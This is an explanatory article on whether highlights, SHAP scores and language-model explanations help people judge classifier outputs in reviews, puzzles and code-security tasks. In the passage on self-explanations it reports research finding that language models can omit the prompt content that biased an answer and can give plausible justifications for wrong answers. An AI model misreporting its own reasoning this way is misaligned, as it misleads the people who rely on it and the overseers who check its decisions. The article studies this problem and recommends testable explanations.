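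Book reviews were an exception. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw highlights for the predicted class did 5 percent better than those who saw only the classifier's confidence. People could easily spot most of its errors on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing obvious mistakes. Highlights may therefore help readers notice an error when they already know enough to recognise it.

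The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both classes when the classifier's confidence was low, and only for the predicted class when it was high. As intended, this made people less likely to follow low-confidence predictions, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. To benefit from doubting a prediction, they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

People's opinions of the classifier's help improved more than their decisions did. In the beer task, 70 percent of participants who saw the hand-selected highlights called the help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the classifier's confidence. For book reviews, the figures were 65 and 49 percent. A company that evaluated its tool only by asking users whether they liked it would therefore overestimate how much the highlights improved decisions.

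A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion, although it used visual puzzles instead of text. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with four kinds of AI support. Most of the gain came from seeing the AI's answer. The researchers found no statistical evidence that heatmaps, written explanations or probabilities improved accuracy further.

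### Programmers and security analysts

These results may not carry over to code. Participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlights could not save them much reading. In a thousand-line file, a highlight that directs a programmer to the right function could save a lot of time even if it did not improve accuracy. But the analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that going through the highlighted tokens added to their work.

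The evidence from programmers is weaker than the evidence from crowd workers. At Facebook, only three people tested the suggested edits, and there was no comparison group.

*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) describes an unpublished experiment with a better design for this purpose. Participants looked for vulnerabilities such as buffer overflows in six pieces of code. Some versions were plain, and others highlighted the code most relevant to VulDeePecker, a neural vulnerability detector. The paper uses 263 of the participants' comments to test how well language models analyse such comments, so it doesn't show whether highlights help people find flaws.

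A useful experiment for a code classifier would include a group that sees the warning and its probability without highlights. Otherwise, a benefit of the warning itself could be mistaken for a benefit of the highlights. The experiment would also need enough false warnings to show whether programmers catch them, and it would measure time as well as accuracy.

### Written explanations by language models

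Suh and colleagues suggest that a language model could answer questions that highlights do not. An analyst could ask what a SHAP score means, or the model could generate questions about how much time and risk the analyst can accept. Written explanations can also express things that separate colours cannot, such as "these two words matter only together" or "the function never checks the index". But Suh and colleagues warn that a language model asked about a classifier's reasoning may give a made-up answer, since that reasoning is unknown.

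A language model describing another classifier has only the information that the developer provides, such as the code and the SHAP scores. Its text may be easier to read than a heatmap, but it can't be more faithful to the classifier than that information is, except by luck. When a language model explains its own decision, its account may still differ from what produced the decision.

The evidence on self-explanations is mixed, but there is little reason to trust them without checking. Research reviewed by Patil found that language models can omit the part of a prompt that biased their answer and can give a plausible justification for a wrong answer. Faithfulness also varied with the model, the task and the form of the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite another study in which numerical attributions identified the important keywords in question answering more faithfully than self-explanations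 did. Their own deletion tests produced consistent results.

Patil got a more encouraging result with DeepSeek-R1, which classified film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each answer. When its answer was correct, the explanation contained more of the words that a simple linear classifier counted as evidence for the label, and fewer that it counted as evidence against. When the answer was wrong, the explanation contained more of the words counted as evidence against the label.

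This pattern may partly follow from the method. The experiment counts words as evidence for or against the class that the linear classifier predicted. If the linear classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, words that support DeepSeek-R1's answer will often count as contrary evidence. An explanation that only justified the wrong answer would therefore produce the same pattern. The result shows that the explanations usually refer to relevant words in the text, but not that those words caused the answers.

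Written explanations seem to affect trust in the same way as highlights, perhaps more strongly. Bansal and colleagues showed people an AI's answers to logic questions from a law school admission test, along with one- or two-sentence explanations written by a human. These explanations did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy compared with showing the AI's confidence, and explaining only the recommended answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

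In the experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2 percent of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent of the wrong answers but agreed with fewer of the correct ones, 75.8 percent. These recovery rates are descriptive, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

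*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people check an AI's answers when different groups are given different supporting information, such as a PDF or material from a language model. Exactly 70 percent of the answers were correct, so accepting many more than that would be a sign of relying on the AI too much. The group given the language model's material accepted more answers and trusted the answering AI more than the other groups did, but did not trust the supporting information more. Asking users whether they trust an explanation could therefore miss its effect on their trust in the AI.

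Security tools have similar problems. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) is about written explanations of warnings from static analysis, which looks for flaws without running the program. In a preliminary study, some explanations presented false alarms as real vulnerabilities or contradicted the analysis tool. The researchers attribute this to the language model seeing only an isolated piece of code. Participants also found the explanations too long, even after the researchers shortened them. They valued a view of how data moved through the program but could not always see how the text related to it.

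The researchers conclude that explanations need visible links to the code and the analysis. For a classifier, such a link can be a claim that the analyst can test. If a language model attributes the high score of `uses_np_no_ml.py` to NumPy, an analyst can add an unused `import numpy` to several other files without machine learning and rerun the classifier. If the files' probabilities hardly change, the import alone is not enough to raise the score, and the explanation needs at least a more specific reason, such as how the file uses NumPy.
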